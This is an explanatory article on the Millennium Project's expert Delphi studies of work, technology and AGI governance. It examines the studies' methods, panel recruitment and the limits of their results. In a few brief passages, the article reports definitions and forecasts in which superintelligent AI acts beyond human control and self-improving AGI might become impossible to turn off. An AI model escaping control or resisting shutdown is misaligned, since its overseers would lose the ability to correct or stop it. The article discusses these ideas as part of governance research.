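# The Millennium Project's Global Delphi Studies on Work, Technology and the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence

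## What is the Millennium Project and what has it studied?

The Millennium Project is a think tank in Washington, D.C. that studies the long-term future, mostly by asking experts in many countries what they expect and what they would do about it. Jerome Glenn, an American futurist, is its chief executive and the lead author of much of its work. Since the mid-2010s, the organisation has run two large, overlapping lines of research, one on how technology will change work by 2050 and the other on how governments and international bodies should control artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly an AI that can handle new problems as well as a person can.

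### The organisation and its Nodes

The Millennium Project grew out of a preliminary study in 1991 under the American Council for the United Nations University, a support group for the UN's research university in Tokyo. A longer feasibility study followed, with the US Environmental Protection Agency, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO each paying for a stage. By the Millennium Project's count, more than 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part. Co-founders Glenn and Theodore Gordon published the results in 1995. The project formally started in 1996 under the American Council and moved to the World Federation of United Nations Associations in 2007. It has been an independent non-profit since 2009 and is not a UN body, despite its historical ties to the UN.

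The Millennium Project regularly publishes the *State of the Future* reports, which review global trends, and a very long manual of methods for studying the future. The Washington office coordinates this work with substantial help from interns, of whom there have been nearly 400 since 1991. Much of the work on the surveys takes place elsewhere, in what the organisation calls Nodes.

A Node is a group of people and institutions that represents the Millennium Project in a country, region or field and recruits participants there. Most Nodes cover a country, but others cover Silicon Valley, the Brussels area, and "arts and media". Under the standard agreement, the Millennium Project's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a Node's members choose their own Chair. For each study, they pick the regional panel of people who will answer the survey. Where the budget allows, they also translate the questionnaire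 and send the answers back in English. They can start their own research too, and if they win a grant for Node work, the Washington office keeps about 10%. Some Nodes are companies. The Polish Node is 4CF, a foresight firm that also makes HalnyX, the software used for the Millennium Project's current survey (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*).

The Millennium Project (2015) counted 56 Nodes, and by November 2026 its *Current Activities* page put the number at 72. Some may be more active than others, since the Millennium Project (2026) claimed "over 70" in an August press release but named only 62 in the margin. Three regional networks, for Europe, Ibero-America and South Asia, help to coordinate the Nodes.

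Respondents to Millennium Project surveys are largely people whom a Node or the Washington office knew to ask. Under the memorandum, Nodes should choose them for their extensive knowledge and their ability to add fresh thinking, perhaps three for each subject area. Choosing respondents this way is sensible for gathering ideas, but it makes the surveys a poor measure of what experts in general believe.

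### Delphis and scenarios

A Delphi is a survey in which experts answer without debating face to face, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. Traditionally, the organisers run several rounds and base each new questionnaire on the answers to the last one. The Millennium Project now uses the real-time Delphi, an online version without rounds, in which participants see others' answers immediately and can change their own until the deadline.

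A scenario is a story that connects the present to a possible future by cause and effect. It is not a prediction. It is meant to show readers what would have to happen along the way, so they can judge whether the story is plausible and where someone might intervene.

Delphi studies and scenarios are easy to confuse because scenario writers often draw on Delphi results. A Delphi study collects ratings and estimates from a panel of known size, while a scenario, however well informed, describes what its writer thought might happen, without a panel's vote.

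### The studies in order

The series began in the mid-2010s with a survey that asked a panel how technology would affect employment by 2050. This led to a much larger project, *Work/Technology 2050*, which the organisation published in 2019. In *Additional Reading*, a summary for the Association of Professional Futurists, Erwin counts nine real-time Delphis over three years, four to build scenarios and five to identify actions. The team wrote three scenarios, and participants in about 30 national workshops then discussed how to respond to them. The workshops produced 93 actions, which international panels assessed.

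The AGI study came next, in three phases. For Phase 1 a steering committee at the Millennium Project wrote 22 questions and chose 55 AI experts and "thought leaders" to address them. The results appeared in August 2023 as the Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this phase. (Two of the 55, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, appear in the report with the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation.)

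Phase 2 was a real-time Delphi that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The panel rated some 40 possible rules for AGI and five models of global governance. The Millennium Project published the results in April 2024 as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. Phase 3 consists of five scenarios that run to 2035. Drafting began in 2024, and the Millennium Project released the scenarios on 15 August 2026 in a 169-page report that also covers the first two phases.

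The latest study is about how AGI might affect what the organisation calls social coherence. In a coherent world, in this sense, people share enough of a common narrative to feel they belong to the same humanity, even if they are not alike. According to the Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, there is little in-depth research on how AGI would affect coherence, beyond its effect on unemployment. The first survey is open until 31 December 2026, an extension Di Berardo announced on 4 December. The plan resembles that of *Work/Technology 2050*, with scenarios next, then national workshops, then further Delphis to assess the workshops' proposals. In the earlier AGI study, the panel rated rules first and the scenarios came last.

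| Study | When | What it produced | Does it rest on a Delphi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work survey | Mid-2010s | Forecasts about work and technology | Yes |
| *Work/Technology 2050* | Published 2019 | Three scenarios and 93 actions | Partly: panels informed the scenarios and rated the actions, but the actions came from workshops |
| AGI study, Phase 1 | Published August 2023 | Views of 55 people on 22 questions | No |
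| AGI study, Phase 2 | Survey late 2023, report April 2024 | Ratings of rules and governance models | Yes |
| AGI study, Phase 3 | Drafted from 2024, published August 2026 | Five scenarios to 2035 | No |
| AGI and social coherence | Survey open until 31 December 2026 | No results yet | Yes |

### Who is speaking in each product

The last column of the table deserves some care, because the organisation's own publicity is loose about it.

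In Phase 1, some of the 55 people gave interviews, some sent written answers, and for others the Millennium Project collected statements they had already made online. Those invited could skip any question. In the Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), slides for a planning meeting in Dubai, Glenn put the number of interviews at about 25 and wrote that the team had "documented another 30", so more than half of the 55 gave no interview. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is on the list "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". The Millennium Project's original press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), accurately described the material as "interviews and collected insights". Three years later, the Millennium Project wrongly described it as "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers".

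In its 2026 overview, the Millennium Project credits Phase 1 with the "consensus views" of the 55 participants, but nobody measured whether they agreed. The team printed each person's answers separately under each question. The participants never had a round in which they read one another's views and reconsidered their own, which is the step that makes a survey a Delphi. Phase 1 is better understood as an anthology. It was useful because it presented a wide range of opinions together before anyone drafted rules.

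Phase 2 did use a Delphi. The team drew on Phase 1 to write the questionnaire, and the panel rated the items and commented on them. Staff then condensed the comments and wrote an executive summary, which sorts the proposals into recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. The summary omits the ratings, so readers can't tell how strongly the panel supported each recommendation. For example, it gives equal weight to compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI and to building software into every AGI for continuous real-time auditing. In the results, 57% of respondents rated compliance 9 or 10, but only 29% gave the auditing software those scores, the lowest share of the seven items in its question. The ratings are therefore a better source for the panel's views than the summary.

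Phase 3 had no panel, and each of its five scenarios is one informed person's story. The writers were Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Glenn. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* introduces them mainly by their books and positions. All but Goertzel were on the team that produced Phase 1, and Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, was one of the 55. The writers could draw on the Phase 2 results, and the Millennium Project sent their drafts out for peer review.

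Glenn's talks and slides also draw on the studies, but no Delphi panel rated them. The same is true of a report on AGI that a small expert group led by Glenn wrote for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a body of former Assembly presidents.

### Narrow, general and super

The AGI study divides AI into three kinds, and its use of the words differs somewhat from everyday use.

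Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is AI with limited purposes. The Millennium Project's examples are systems that diagnose cancer or drive a car, as well as generative AI, which answers questions, writes code and summarises reports. Under the study's definition, AGI requires more than breadth, so a chatbot that can discuss almost anything still counts as ANI, though many people would not call it "narrow".

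In 2023, the organisation adopted a definition of AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, and act autonomously to address new and complex problems with strategies as good as or better than a human's. According to the 2024 report, such a system could, for example, pursue an objective by looking up data, telephoning people, and rewriting its own code to gain any ability it lacked.

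In the Millennium Project's 2024 wording, artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals and acts independently of human control, in ways that humans cannot understand. This puts the boundary between AGI and ASI mostly at control, so a machine far more intelligent than any person would still be an AGI if it did as it was told. Others draw the boundary by ability. In Phase 1, for example, Goertzel used ASI for a general AI that had passed the human level. The 2024 definition explains why the study is about governing AGI. The Millennium Project suspects that nobody can directly control how ASI emerges, and if so, rules have to be in place at the AGI stage.

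In April 2024 the Millennium Project wrote that AGI "does not exist yet", but that many AGI experts thought it could exist within three to five years, which would mean 2027 to 2029.

Two years later Glenn redrew the map. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the UNCPGA dated May, split AGI into three stages:

- **Early AGI** equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. By this definition, Glenn noted, "some say we have achieved AGI".
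- **Mid AGI** can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively, each improvement helping with the next. Glenn thought this possible in two to five years and warned that without regulation people might be unable to turn it off.
- **Later AGI** is the transition to an ASI beyond human control. Some believe, according to Glenn, that a sentient non-biological species will emerge from the interactions of millions of AGI agents.

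In 2023, an AI had to be able to edit its own code to count as AGI, but that ability is now part of only the second stage. Whether the sentence from 2024 is still true therefore depends on the definition. It still held in May 2026 under the 2023 definition, because Glenn estimated that such systems were two to five years away, but it may be out of date under the definition of Early AGI. The expected arrival of self-rewriting AI has also slipped slightly, from 2027–2029 to 2028–2031, while the new first stage allows people to say that AGI is already here.

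In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them defined AGI or gave a test for it.

The 2023 definition is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify what counts as a system's own code. An AI agent that modifies the program it runs on is editing its own code in a weak sense, and coding agents can already do that. Redesigning and retraining the underlying model without human help would be a much greater feat.

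The older definition applies to the Phase 2 ratings. In late 2023, the panel rated rules for a future machine that edits its own code and acts on its own, which is Mid AGI in Glenn's newer terms. It would be hard to justify quoting the ratings as the panel's advice on the systems that Huang and Brockman had in mind.

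## How does a real-time Delphi work?

The real-time Delphi is a faster version of the much older Delphi method and shares most of its strengths and faults. The Millennium Project used it for the 2023 survey on AGI and is using it for the current one on social coherence.

### The classic Delphi in rounds

Researchers at RAND, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, developed the Delphi method to get better forecasts from groups of experts. Sackman, in a RAND report on the method, dated its origin to the late 1940s, while The Millennium Project dates it to the late 1950s.

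Researchers at RAND had noticed that experts meeting in person often settled questions for bad reasons. Gordon (2016) writes in *The Delphi Method* that the loudest person could prevail over someone with a better argument, and that people were reluctant to drop an opinion they had already stated in front of colleagues. The researchers therefore kept the experts apart, concealed who had said what, and sent the group's answers and reasons back to everyone. Gordon calls anonymity and feedback the two irreducible elements of the method.

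Gordon explains the rounds with an imaginary survey about when people will first land on Mars:

1. Each expert gives a date, and the researchers work out the range.
2. The researchers send everyone the range. They ask the people at either extreme to reconsider and to give their reasons. Someone with a very late date might argue that robots can do the work, so there is little point in paying for astronauts.
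3. The researchers send out a summary of these reasons with the group's new estimate. Everyone reconsiders, and anyone may try to refute the extreme views, for example by arguing that some engineering work requires people on the spot.
4. The arguments and the latest estimate go out once more, and the panel answers for the last time.

Running a Delphi in rounds is slow. A single round can easily take three weeks, and Gordon allows three to four months for three rounds. People also drop out along the way, so *The Delphi method*, a chapter in OTexts' online forecasting textbook, advises against too many rounds and says two or three are usually enough.

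### Removing the rounds

The real-time form dates from 2006, when Gordon and Adam Pease, the head of a small software company, described a Delphi without rounds in *RT Delphi*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for the early work because it wanted a quicker way to collect judgments in tactical situations. The paper's example was a Millennium Project exercise to prioritize strategies against terrorism by a single deranged individual.

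The Millennium Project first used a website that Gordon built, then a platform of its own called the Global Futures Intelligence System, and later HalnyX. It now uses only HalnyX 2.0, which the Polish Node designed in close cooperation with the Project.

A real-time Delphi is faster than a classic one, but it also changes who handles the reasons participants give for their answers. In a classic Delphi, researchers condense the arguments for extreme opinions so that each gets equal weight and eloquence counts for less. In a real-time Delphi, participants read one another's comments directly. They get more detail immediately, but a well-written comment can again have more influence than it deserves. Some platforms add to this effect. On Durvey, a newer real-time platform, organisers can let participants "like" comments, which makes popular arguments more prominent, as Steiner (2026) explains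 in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. Steiner, who helped to develop Durvey, notes that a proper analysis of the comments still has to wait for the researchers.

### One participant's session

The current survey is about how to make AGI more likely to strengthen social coherence by 2035 rather than weaken it. Suppose a sociologist wants to take part. Following the procedure Di Berardo describes, they send Glenn a paragraph about their work in the area, join the panel, and log in to HalnyX. The item and numbers below are invented, but the steps are those of a typical real-time Delphi.

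**Rating.** One item is a proposal to label all AI-generated news videos. The sociologist gives it 4 out of 10 for its likely effect on coherence and writes a sentence explaining why. Participants can skip questions, and in the 2023 survey on AGI they were instructed to answer only those they felt comfortable with.

The software adds the participant's answer of 4 to its database, then recalculates and displays the group's average, which is 8. A good display also shows how widely the answers vary. One that Gordon describes divides the range between the lowest and highest answers into five equal bands and shows how many people answered in each. In Gordon's sample table, the average of 60 people's answers is 46.6, but 14 of them answered between 10 and 28, and two answered above 82.

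The sociologist opens the comments to read the participants' reasons. One participant cites a trial of such labels that the sociologist had never heard of, while another writes only that labels are essential.

**Revising.** The sociologist can raise the rating, leave it unchanged, or add a comment about what the others have missed. Nobody has to look at the item again, because a real-time Delphi has no second questionnaire.

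A week later the sociologist logs in again and sees their earlier answers next to the group result, which has changed since. They can change any of their answers until the deadline, when the organisers close the survey and the latest answers become final.

A real-time Delphi keeps panelists' answers anonymous but can name the panelists. The Millennium Project promised in its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) to list participants in the report unless they objected, and not to connect a name to an answer unless the person had signed the comment.

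Participants join at different times, so they react to different information. The first see almost no responses from others, while the last see a nearly finished result. The extension of the current survey gives early participants time to come back. If they don't, the results will still include the ratings they gave when there was little to read.

Platforms also differ in when they reveal the group's view. *Real-Time Delphi*, a method description from the German research institute IZT, presents a version in which everyone can read the others' assessments from the start. Durvey can withhold them until a participant has answered, or until a set number of people have. The timing matters a great deal because a rating is independent evidence of what someone thinks if they give it before seeing the group's view, but may partly repeat that view if they give it afterwards.

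The first panel will influence more than the ratings, because its ideas will be used in the scenarios that the Node Chairs take into the national workshops. No panel is scheduled to vote on the scenarios. After the later Delphis, a final report will go to leaders in politics, business, universities, NGOs and the UN.

### Does the real-time form give the same answers?

Gordon tried the method early on, in a Millennium Project study of energy. In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007) judged the information it produced to be as rich as that from the slower method. This is weak evidence, because Gordon had helped to invent the method he was assessing.

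*Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach* (Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues, 2011) compared real-time surveys with conventional ones and found no significant differences. But the surveys also differed in their data, participants, times and places, and these differences could easily have hidden a real effect of the format.

The best evidence comparing real-time and multi-round Delphis is a randomised trial from medicine. *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (Quirke, Battin and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 222 parents, carers, health workers and researchers to a real-time Delphi or to one with three rounds. The aim was to agree on a list of outcomes that every trial of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in newborn babies, should measure. Both groups rated the importance of the same outcomes, eventually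 92 of them, on a scale of 1 to 9. People in the real-time group saw how others had rated an outcome only after rating it themselves. The team had 17 people answer early so that everyone else would have ratings to see.

| | Real-time | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the survey | 92 of 111 (83%) | 60 of 111 (54%) |
| Time open, including recruitment | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Outcomes the group agreed to include | 65 | 50 |
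| Standard deviation of ratings, first to last | 1.92 to 1.87 | 2.17 to 2.08 |

The real-time form retained far more participants, though mainly because it required less of them. In the group that worked in rounds, 85% finished the first round, and the losses came when participants had to return for the second and third.

The two groups reached the same verdict on 67 of the 92 outcomes. On the other 25, one group agreed on whether to include the outcome and the other was undecided, so they never reached opposite verdicts. The real-time group was more favourable in 23 of those 25 cases, but chance differences between the groups or the heavy dropout from the rounds could explain this, so it doesn't show that real-time Delphis generally produce more approval. Still, the format may matter for any study whose main result is a list of things the panel supports.

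Quirke and colleagues' conclusion that opinions converged better in the real-time form holds only for the ratings that people chose to revise, for which the standard deviation fell from 2.07 to 1.68. Most ratings never changed, including about 86% of those from people who joined after the first 17. The fall in spread across the whole real-time group was small enough to be due to chance. For readers of the Millennium Project's studies, the main lesson is probably that participants in a real-time Delphi can reconsider their answers but usually don't.

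### Conformity

A long-standing complaint about Delphi is that seeing the group's numbers can pressure participants to conform, just as a meeting can. Gordon reports that Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review found Delphi no more accurate than other methods and attributed its consensus to pressure on people with extreme opinions.

In an invented example of how this could happen, five people privately rate a proposal 9, 9, 8, 4 and 3, an average of 6.6. The three who like it happen to answer first, and their average is about 8.7. The other two see that average before they answer and move halfway towards it, so the 4 becomes 6.3 and the 3 becomes 5.8. The group's average is now 7.6, which makes the proposal look more popular even though nobody has learned anything about it.

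If the two sceptics log in first instead, their average is 3.5. If the other three then move halfway towards that, the group average ends at about 5.1. The same five private opinions can therefore produce an average of 5.1 or 7.6, depending only on who logged in first.

Real participants seem to be less easily swayed than this. In the trial by Quirke and colleagues, a large majority of ratings didn't change after people saw the group's view. Those who revised their ratings moved towards the group, and the team estimated that the first person to join would close about 78% of the gap to the final average, and the last person all of it. Part of this difference may come from how they measured it, because a late joiner sees an average that is already close to the final one, while an early joiner may be moving towards an average that later shifts. The trial also had people rate each outcome before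 they saw the group's results, so any later change was visible. If a platform shows the group's view from the start, people never give a private rating first, so nobody can check how far they moved.

Gordon concedes that people with extreme views have to work harder in a Delphi, since the organisers want reasons from them, and that someone without strong feelings may switch just to avoid writing an explanation. But he replies that people who do hold strong opinions will explain them, and that the reasons for disagreement are now a more useful product than consensus. This is a good defence of a Delphi that publishes its disagreements, but a weak defence of one that publishes only the group's favourites. Gordon also cites a 2001 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, who compared Delphi with other structured ways of consulting groups and found no clear reason to prefer any of them to Delphi.

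Participants don't always change a rating to conform. A sociologist who moves from 4 to 7 after reading about an unfamiliar trial has learned something, but one who makes the same change after seeing the average may only have followed the group. Since the final rating is the same, only a record of first ratings and reasons could help to tell the two cases apart.

### Who counts as an expert?

Delphi results get much of their authority from the participants being called experts, a term organisers can define very loosely. Some researchers have asked participants to rate their own expertise on each question, from daily work in the field down to no knowledge of it, and given more weight to those who rated themselves highly. Gordon finds only weak evidence that this helps, and it comes from obscure questions with known answers. He also worries that people with good ideas would stay away if they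 had to admit ignorance first. On problems such as poverty, he doubts that expert answers deserve more weight, because if experts knew the answer, they might have solved the problem already.

Organisers could be stricter by matching each question to people with the right background, setting qualifying questions, or tracking whose past forecasts came true. Each of these takes considerable work, and a test of competence may offend the people the organisers most want to recruit.

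The Millennium Project has screened respondents less strictly, by inviting people with relevant experience and letting them skip questions. That is reasonable for a questionnaire that covers topics from software to international law, but people who feel confident enough to answer a question may not know much about it, and different questions may be answered by different people.

The right expertise also depends on the kind of question. Gordon distinguishes forecasts of what will happen, judgments of what ought to happen, and proposals for how to bring it about. An AI engineer may be able to forecast what a system will do but have no special insight into what future people should want. Many questions about AGI governance involve all three, so a single rating of a proposed rule can mix a guess about whether the rule would work with a view about whether it would be right.

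### Is agreement a sign of accuracy?

The founders of Delphi sought consensus because they thought experts who agreed were more likely to be right. Norman Dalkey of RAND tested this in 1970 using obscure questions with known answers and found weak support for it. In RAND's experiments with such questions, the group's median usually moved towards the truth as people reconsidered their answers. When no one could check the answer, the experimenters could only observe that opinions converged.

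Questions about 2035 or 2050 are of the second kind for now. Early forecasts have a mixed record. In 1964 Gordon and Olaf Helmer published RAND's first big Delphi, in which 82 people forecast developments in science and technology. The panel was right about oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automatic translation, but wrong about fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. It also underestimated the world's population in 2000, which it expected to be below 6 billion. Gordon thinks Delphi is probably no more accurate than any expert, and values it as a way to collect ideas and explore possibilities.

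He also cautions that one panel's results don't predict what a larger population, or even another Delphi panel, would answer. In the forecasting textbook, "consensus" means only that the answers vary little enough to satisfy the organisers.

### What a share of 9s and 10s leaves out

In the AGI study, 57% of respondents rated compliance with a possible UN convention 9 or 10. A figure like this doesn't show how the rest of the panel answered. It would be 57% whether the other respondents all gave an 8 or all gave a 1.

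| | Panel A: the rest give 8 | Panel B: the rest give 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share rating 9 or 10 | 57% | 57% |
| Median | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Range of the middle half | 8 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

The two panels have the same headline share and the same median, even though Panel A nearly agrees and Panel B has a large minority that strongly objects. Gordon recommends the median over the average because a few extreme answers have little effect on it. Because the median can hide disagreement, he also tells analysts to publish the spread, usually as the range of the middle half of the answers, and to take special care when a panel splits into two camps.

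The share also doesn't show whether people revised their ratings. In the five-person example, two people (40%) rate the proposal 9 whether or not the sceptics give way to the group. If the sceptics answer first, the share falls to zero. To know what a panel really thought, a reader needs the full distribution of ratings for each item, the number of people who answered it, and the number who changed their rating after seeing the others'.

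### Should AI systems answer too?

The current survey prompted Bruce Lloyd, a long-time supporter of the Millennium Project, to ask in October 2026 whether the world's best AI systems should join people on a panel. Lloyd gathered output on the survey's question from ten AI models and used Google's Gemini Notebook to turn it into 13 slides. Wood (2026) published the slides in *AGI and Social Coherence* and encouraged readers to look at them before giving their own "human opinions" in the survey.

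There is a decent case for this. If a Delphi mainly produces ideas, the source of a good one shouldn't matter much, and panellists in an anonymous format already judge arguments without knowing who made them. AI systems can also read far more of the relevant literature than a busy panellist can.

Counting AI models as respondents is harder to defend. Answers from ten models trained on much of the same text are not independent, and anyone could run one model a thousand times and outnumber a human panel. The Gemini summary in Lloyd's slides can also hide disagreement among the ten models. The companies that make the models have a stake in how the world governs AGI. Part of the reason to ask humans what kind of society people should want is that they will have to live in it.

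The order also matters, because someone who reads the slides before rating the proposals is in the same position as the two sceptics in the example above, with an AI summary in place of the early voters. It would be safer to give AI systems the same questionnaire, collect and report their answers separately, and show their arguments to the human panelists only after the panelists have given a first rating.

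Glenn has already compared human and AI answers. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* has a slide showing the contents of his 2025 book on AGI governance, which include "Answers compared with AI". A comparison made after the survey has closed can't sway the panel. But the results of the first two phases had been public since 2023 and 2024, so a model might agree with the experts because it had learned from their published answers. A survey that is still open, like the present one, offers a cleaner test, provided the models answer before the results are published and have no access to the panel's comments.

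Chatbots probably drafted some of the answers, since the organisers can't easily stop people from using one when they fill in a questionnaire online. The organisers could at least ask participants whether they had done so.

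## Who answered, and how were they recruited?

Because the Millennium Project recruits mostly through its own network, some of the same people turn up in study after study.

### Invitations

The Nodes selected the participants for *Work/Technology 2050*. They also selected participants for Phase 2 of the AGI study, with help from what The Millennium Project calls "additional Millennium Project relations", presumably its other contacts.

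Anyone who found the Phase 2 invitation online could also join, although it was addressed to people recommended for their experience in a relevant field. The Millennium Project posted it on its website, with a link and an access code, on 20 November 2023, five days after the survey began.

Glenn screens applicants for the current survey on social coherence, who each send him a paragraph about their work. Di Berardo invites futurists, AGI researchers, philosophers, social scientists and people with "fresh insights", and mentions no minimum qualification, so selection probably depends heavily on Glenn's judgment. This should keep out people who are merely curious, but it may also favour applicants whose idea of relevant work resembles Glenn's.

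None of these methods gives a response rate (the share of invited people who answered), because each Node approached its own contacts and an unknown number of people read the public invitation. About two thirds of those who signed in to Phase 2 answered at least one question, but this figure leaves out everyone who saw the invitation and ignored it.

A margin of error would also be meaningless, because calculating one requires that each member of the population had a known chance of selection. There is no register of experts on AGI governance to draw from, and a person's chance of being asked depended heavily on whom they knew. Treating the 229 people who answered in Phase 2 as a random sample from a large population would give a margin of about 6.5 percentage points either way. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would shrink that margin without correcting the network's bias.

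### The work panels

The first work survey had 298 participants, whom the Nodes had picked as leading experts and original thinkers. Daheim and Wintermann, in *2050*, give their occupations:

| Occupation | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| University | 24% |
| Business | 18% |
| Independent consultant or author | 16% |
| Think tank | 15% |
| Government | 9% |
| NGO | 8% |
| UN or other international organisation | 2% |
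| Other or no affiliation | 8% |

Men outnumbered women by four to one. Thirty-seven percent of the panel came from Europe and 33 percent from North America.

The organisers also asked participants how much they knew about each field. Those with more expertise in AI and technology expected worldwide unemployment of 14% by 2020, against 11% for the panel as a whole. Estimates for 2050 also differed by region, averaging 21% among Europeans and 26% among North Americans. A panel with more AI specialists or fewer Europeans would probably have produced a higher overall estimate.

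The published participant counts for the later work surveys are inconsistent. In the full report on *Work/Technology 2050*, The Millennium Project puts the total for all nine Delphis at "more than 450" people from over 50 countries. But in the introduction it writes that over 450 people reviewed the draft scenarios in just three of the Delphis, and in the acknowledgements it gives the total for all nine as "some 500". A chart by Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that published Daheim and Wintermann's account, also gives 450 as the figure for the three scenario reviews.

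The figure of 450 can be right in both places only if almost everyone who answered the first survey or rated the actions also reviewed a scenario. This is possible, since Nodes tend to ask the same people again, but someone may simply have reused the figure. The figure also doesn't show how many people rated any one of the 93 actions. Separate panels assessed the actions for government, business, science, education and culture, and the report charts each panel's regions and professions.

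### How the 55 came together

For Phase 1 of the AGI study, the steering committee reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources before drawing up its list of "AGI experts and thought leaders". By June 2023 the team had interviewed about half of the contributors and taken the views of the rest from recent online interviews and comments, according to The Millennium Project's *Transition to Artificial General Intelligence study update* (2023).

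Some of the best-known contributors therefore never answered the questionnaire. The clearest case is Sam Altman, whose entry comes from public material and uses OpenAI's corporate "we". South Asia Foresight's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, an announcement of the book based on the study, is wrong to say that Altman responded to the 22 questions. It says the same of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, but the participant lists don't show how the team obtained their views, so there is no good reason to count them as respondents either.

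The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) lists all the contributors, 49 by name and six anonymously. The anonymous six include both Russian contributors and three of the six from China. Nine of the people named were at OpenAI or Google, and Geoffrey Hinton had recently left Google. Two worked for the UN. The list also includes a science fiction writer and a doctoral student, so the organisation's usual label for the group, "AGI leaders", overstates the standing of some of them. Glenn was more careful in his slides for the Dubai meeting, The Millennium Project's *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting* (2023), where he put "experts" in quotation marks.

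In September 2023, a discussion group at the Finland Futures Research Centre, where the Finnish Node is based, reviewed the Phase 1 results. *Presentation of the Report Phase 1 by the Millennium Project* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023) records the group's comments that the interviewees were overwhelmingly male and mostly from the US or China. The group wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would have answered differently, and suggested analysing the answers by background. These criticisms are fair, though they would matter more if Phase 1 had counted votes. Because it collected arguments, it needed a wide range of them more than a balanced list of interviewees, but interviewing mostly people from two countries would have made it hard to find arguments that are common in places like Lagos or Jakarta.

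Phase 1 had two funders: the Dubai Future Foundation, which later hosted the Dubai meeting, and the Future of Life Institute, which had two of its own people among the 55. Heinonen and Pättikangas found many contributors who opposed regulating the development of AGI at all, which suggests that the institute had not paid for support for its campaigns. The questions are more slanted towards regulation than the answers. One is what enforcement powers a UN convention on AGI will need, which presupposes that there should be a convention.

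### Counting the Phase 2 panel

The size of the panel matters most in Phase 2, which produced the ratings. Several totals are in circulation, and they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 338 | People who signed in, from 65 countries |
| 335 | "People" surveyed, in the 2026 publicity |
| 306 | People behind the published regional shares (inferred from the percentages) |
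| 229 | People who gave at least one answer |
| 225 | People left if 113 of the 338 gave no answer |
| 214 | Participants named in the appendix, from 47 countries |

The original report is inconsistent about how many people answered. It counts 229 people who answered and 113 who did not, which makes 342, but only 338 signed in. Subtracting the 113 from 338 gives 225 instead of 229. A few late answers may have arrived after someone counted the people who had not answered, or a few people may have signed in twice. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, and 229 is the better number to quote because the report states it directly.

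The figure of 335 is more misleading. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes Phase 2 as a survey "of 335 people from 65 countries". That is three fewer than the number who signed in, and about a third of those who signed in never answered a question. Some only wanted to read the proposed rules, which the organisers considered a valid use of the site. The count of 65 countries also includes everyone who signed in. The named participants come from 47 countries, the number South Asia Foresight gives for the panel.

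Some participants probably asked to stay off the published list, which would explain why it is 15 names short of 229.

Far fewer than 229 people may have rated any one item. The panel gave 2,109 answers, counting both ratings and comments, or about nine per person. There were 41 possible requirements and five governance models to rate. If each rating counted as one answer, the average item would have had about 46 ratings even if nobody had written a comment. The organisers may have counted differently, for instance by treating a whole page of ratings as one answer, and then the number of raters could be much higher. The results give a percentage for each item but not the number of people behind it, so a figure such as 57% could represent well over a hundred people or a few dozen.

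### Where they lived

The regional shares in the appendix to the Phase 2 report fit a total of 306 people almost exactly, but don't fit 229. They therefore seem to describe most of those who signed in, including many who never answered. Counting the 214 named participants by country gives a similar regional breakdown, so this makes little difference.

| Region | First work survey | Phase 2, published shares | Phase 2, named participants | World population (approximate) |
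|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37% | 38.6% | 39% | 9% |
| North America | 33% | 21.6% | 19% | 5% |
| Latin America | 17% | 18.6% | 21% | 8% |
| Asia | 8%, including the Pacific | 17.3% | 17% | 59% |
| Africa | 2% | 3.0% | 2% | 18% |
| Other or unknown | 3% | 1.0% | 2% | 1% |

Europe and North America each had a share of the Phase 2 panel more than four times their share of the world's population. Latin America's panel share was about twice its population share, while Asia's was less than a third and Africa's about a sixth. The balance had improved since the first work survey, when North America supplied a third of the participants.

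The breakdown by country shows the effect of recruiting through Nodes even more clearly, because a small country could easily outnumber a much larger one if somebody local put effort into the survey. Bulgaria has 12 people on the list and India has two. South Korea has 11 and Japan has none, although both countries had Nodes in 2019. Africa has four, one each from Egypt, Libya, Kenya and Cameroon.

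Much of the questionnaire was about a UN agency and rules that every country would have to accept. Four named participants from Africa can't show whether governments there would find such an agency legitimate, though a Delphi panel doesn't have to mirror the world's population and AI expertise is unevenly spread.

Of the people who gave their gender in Phase 2, 76% were men, slightly fewer than in the first work survey.

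### Who they were

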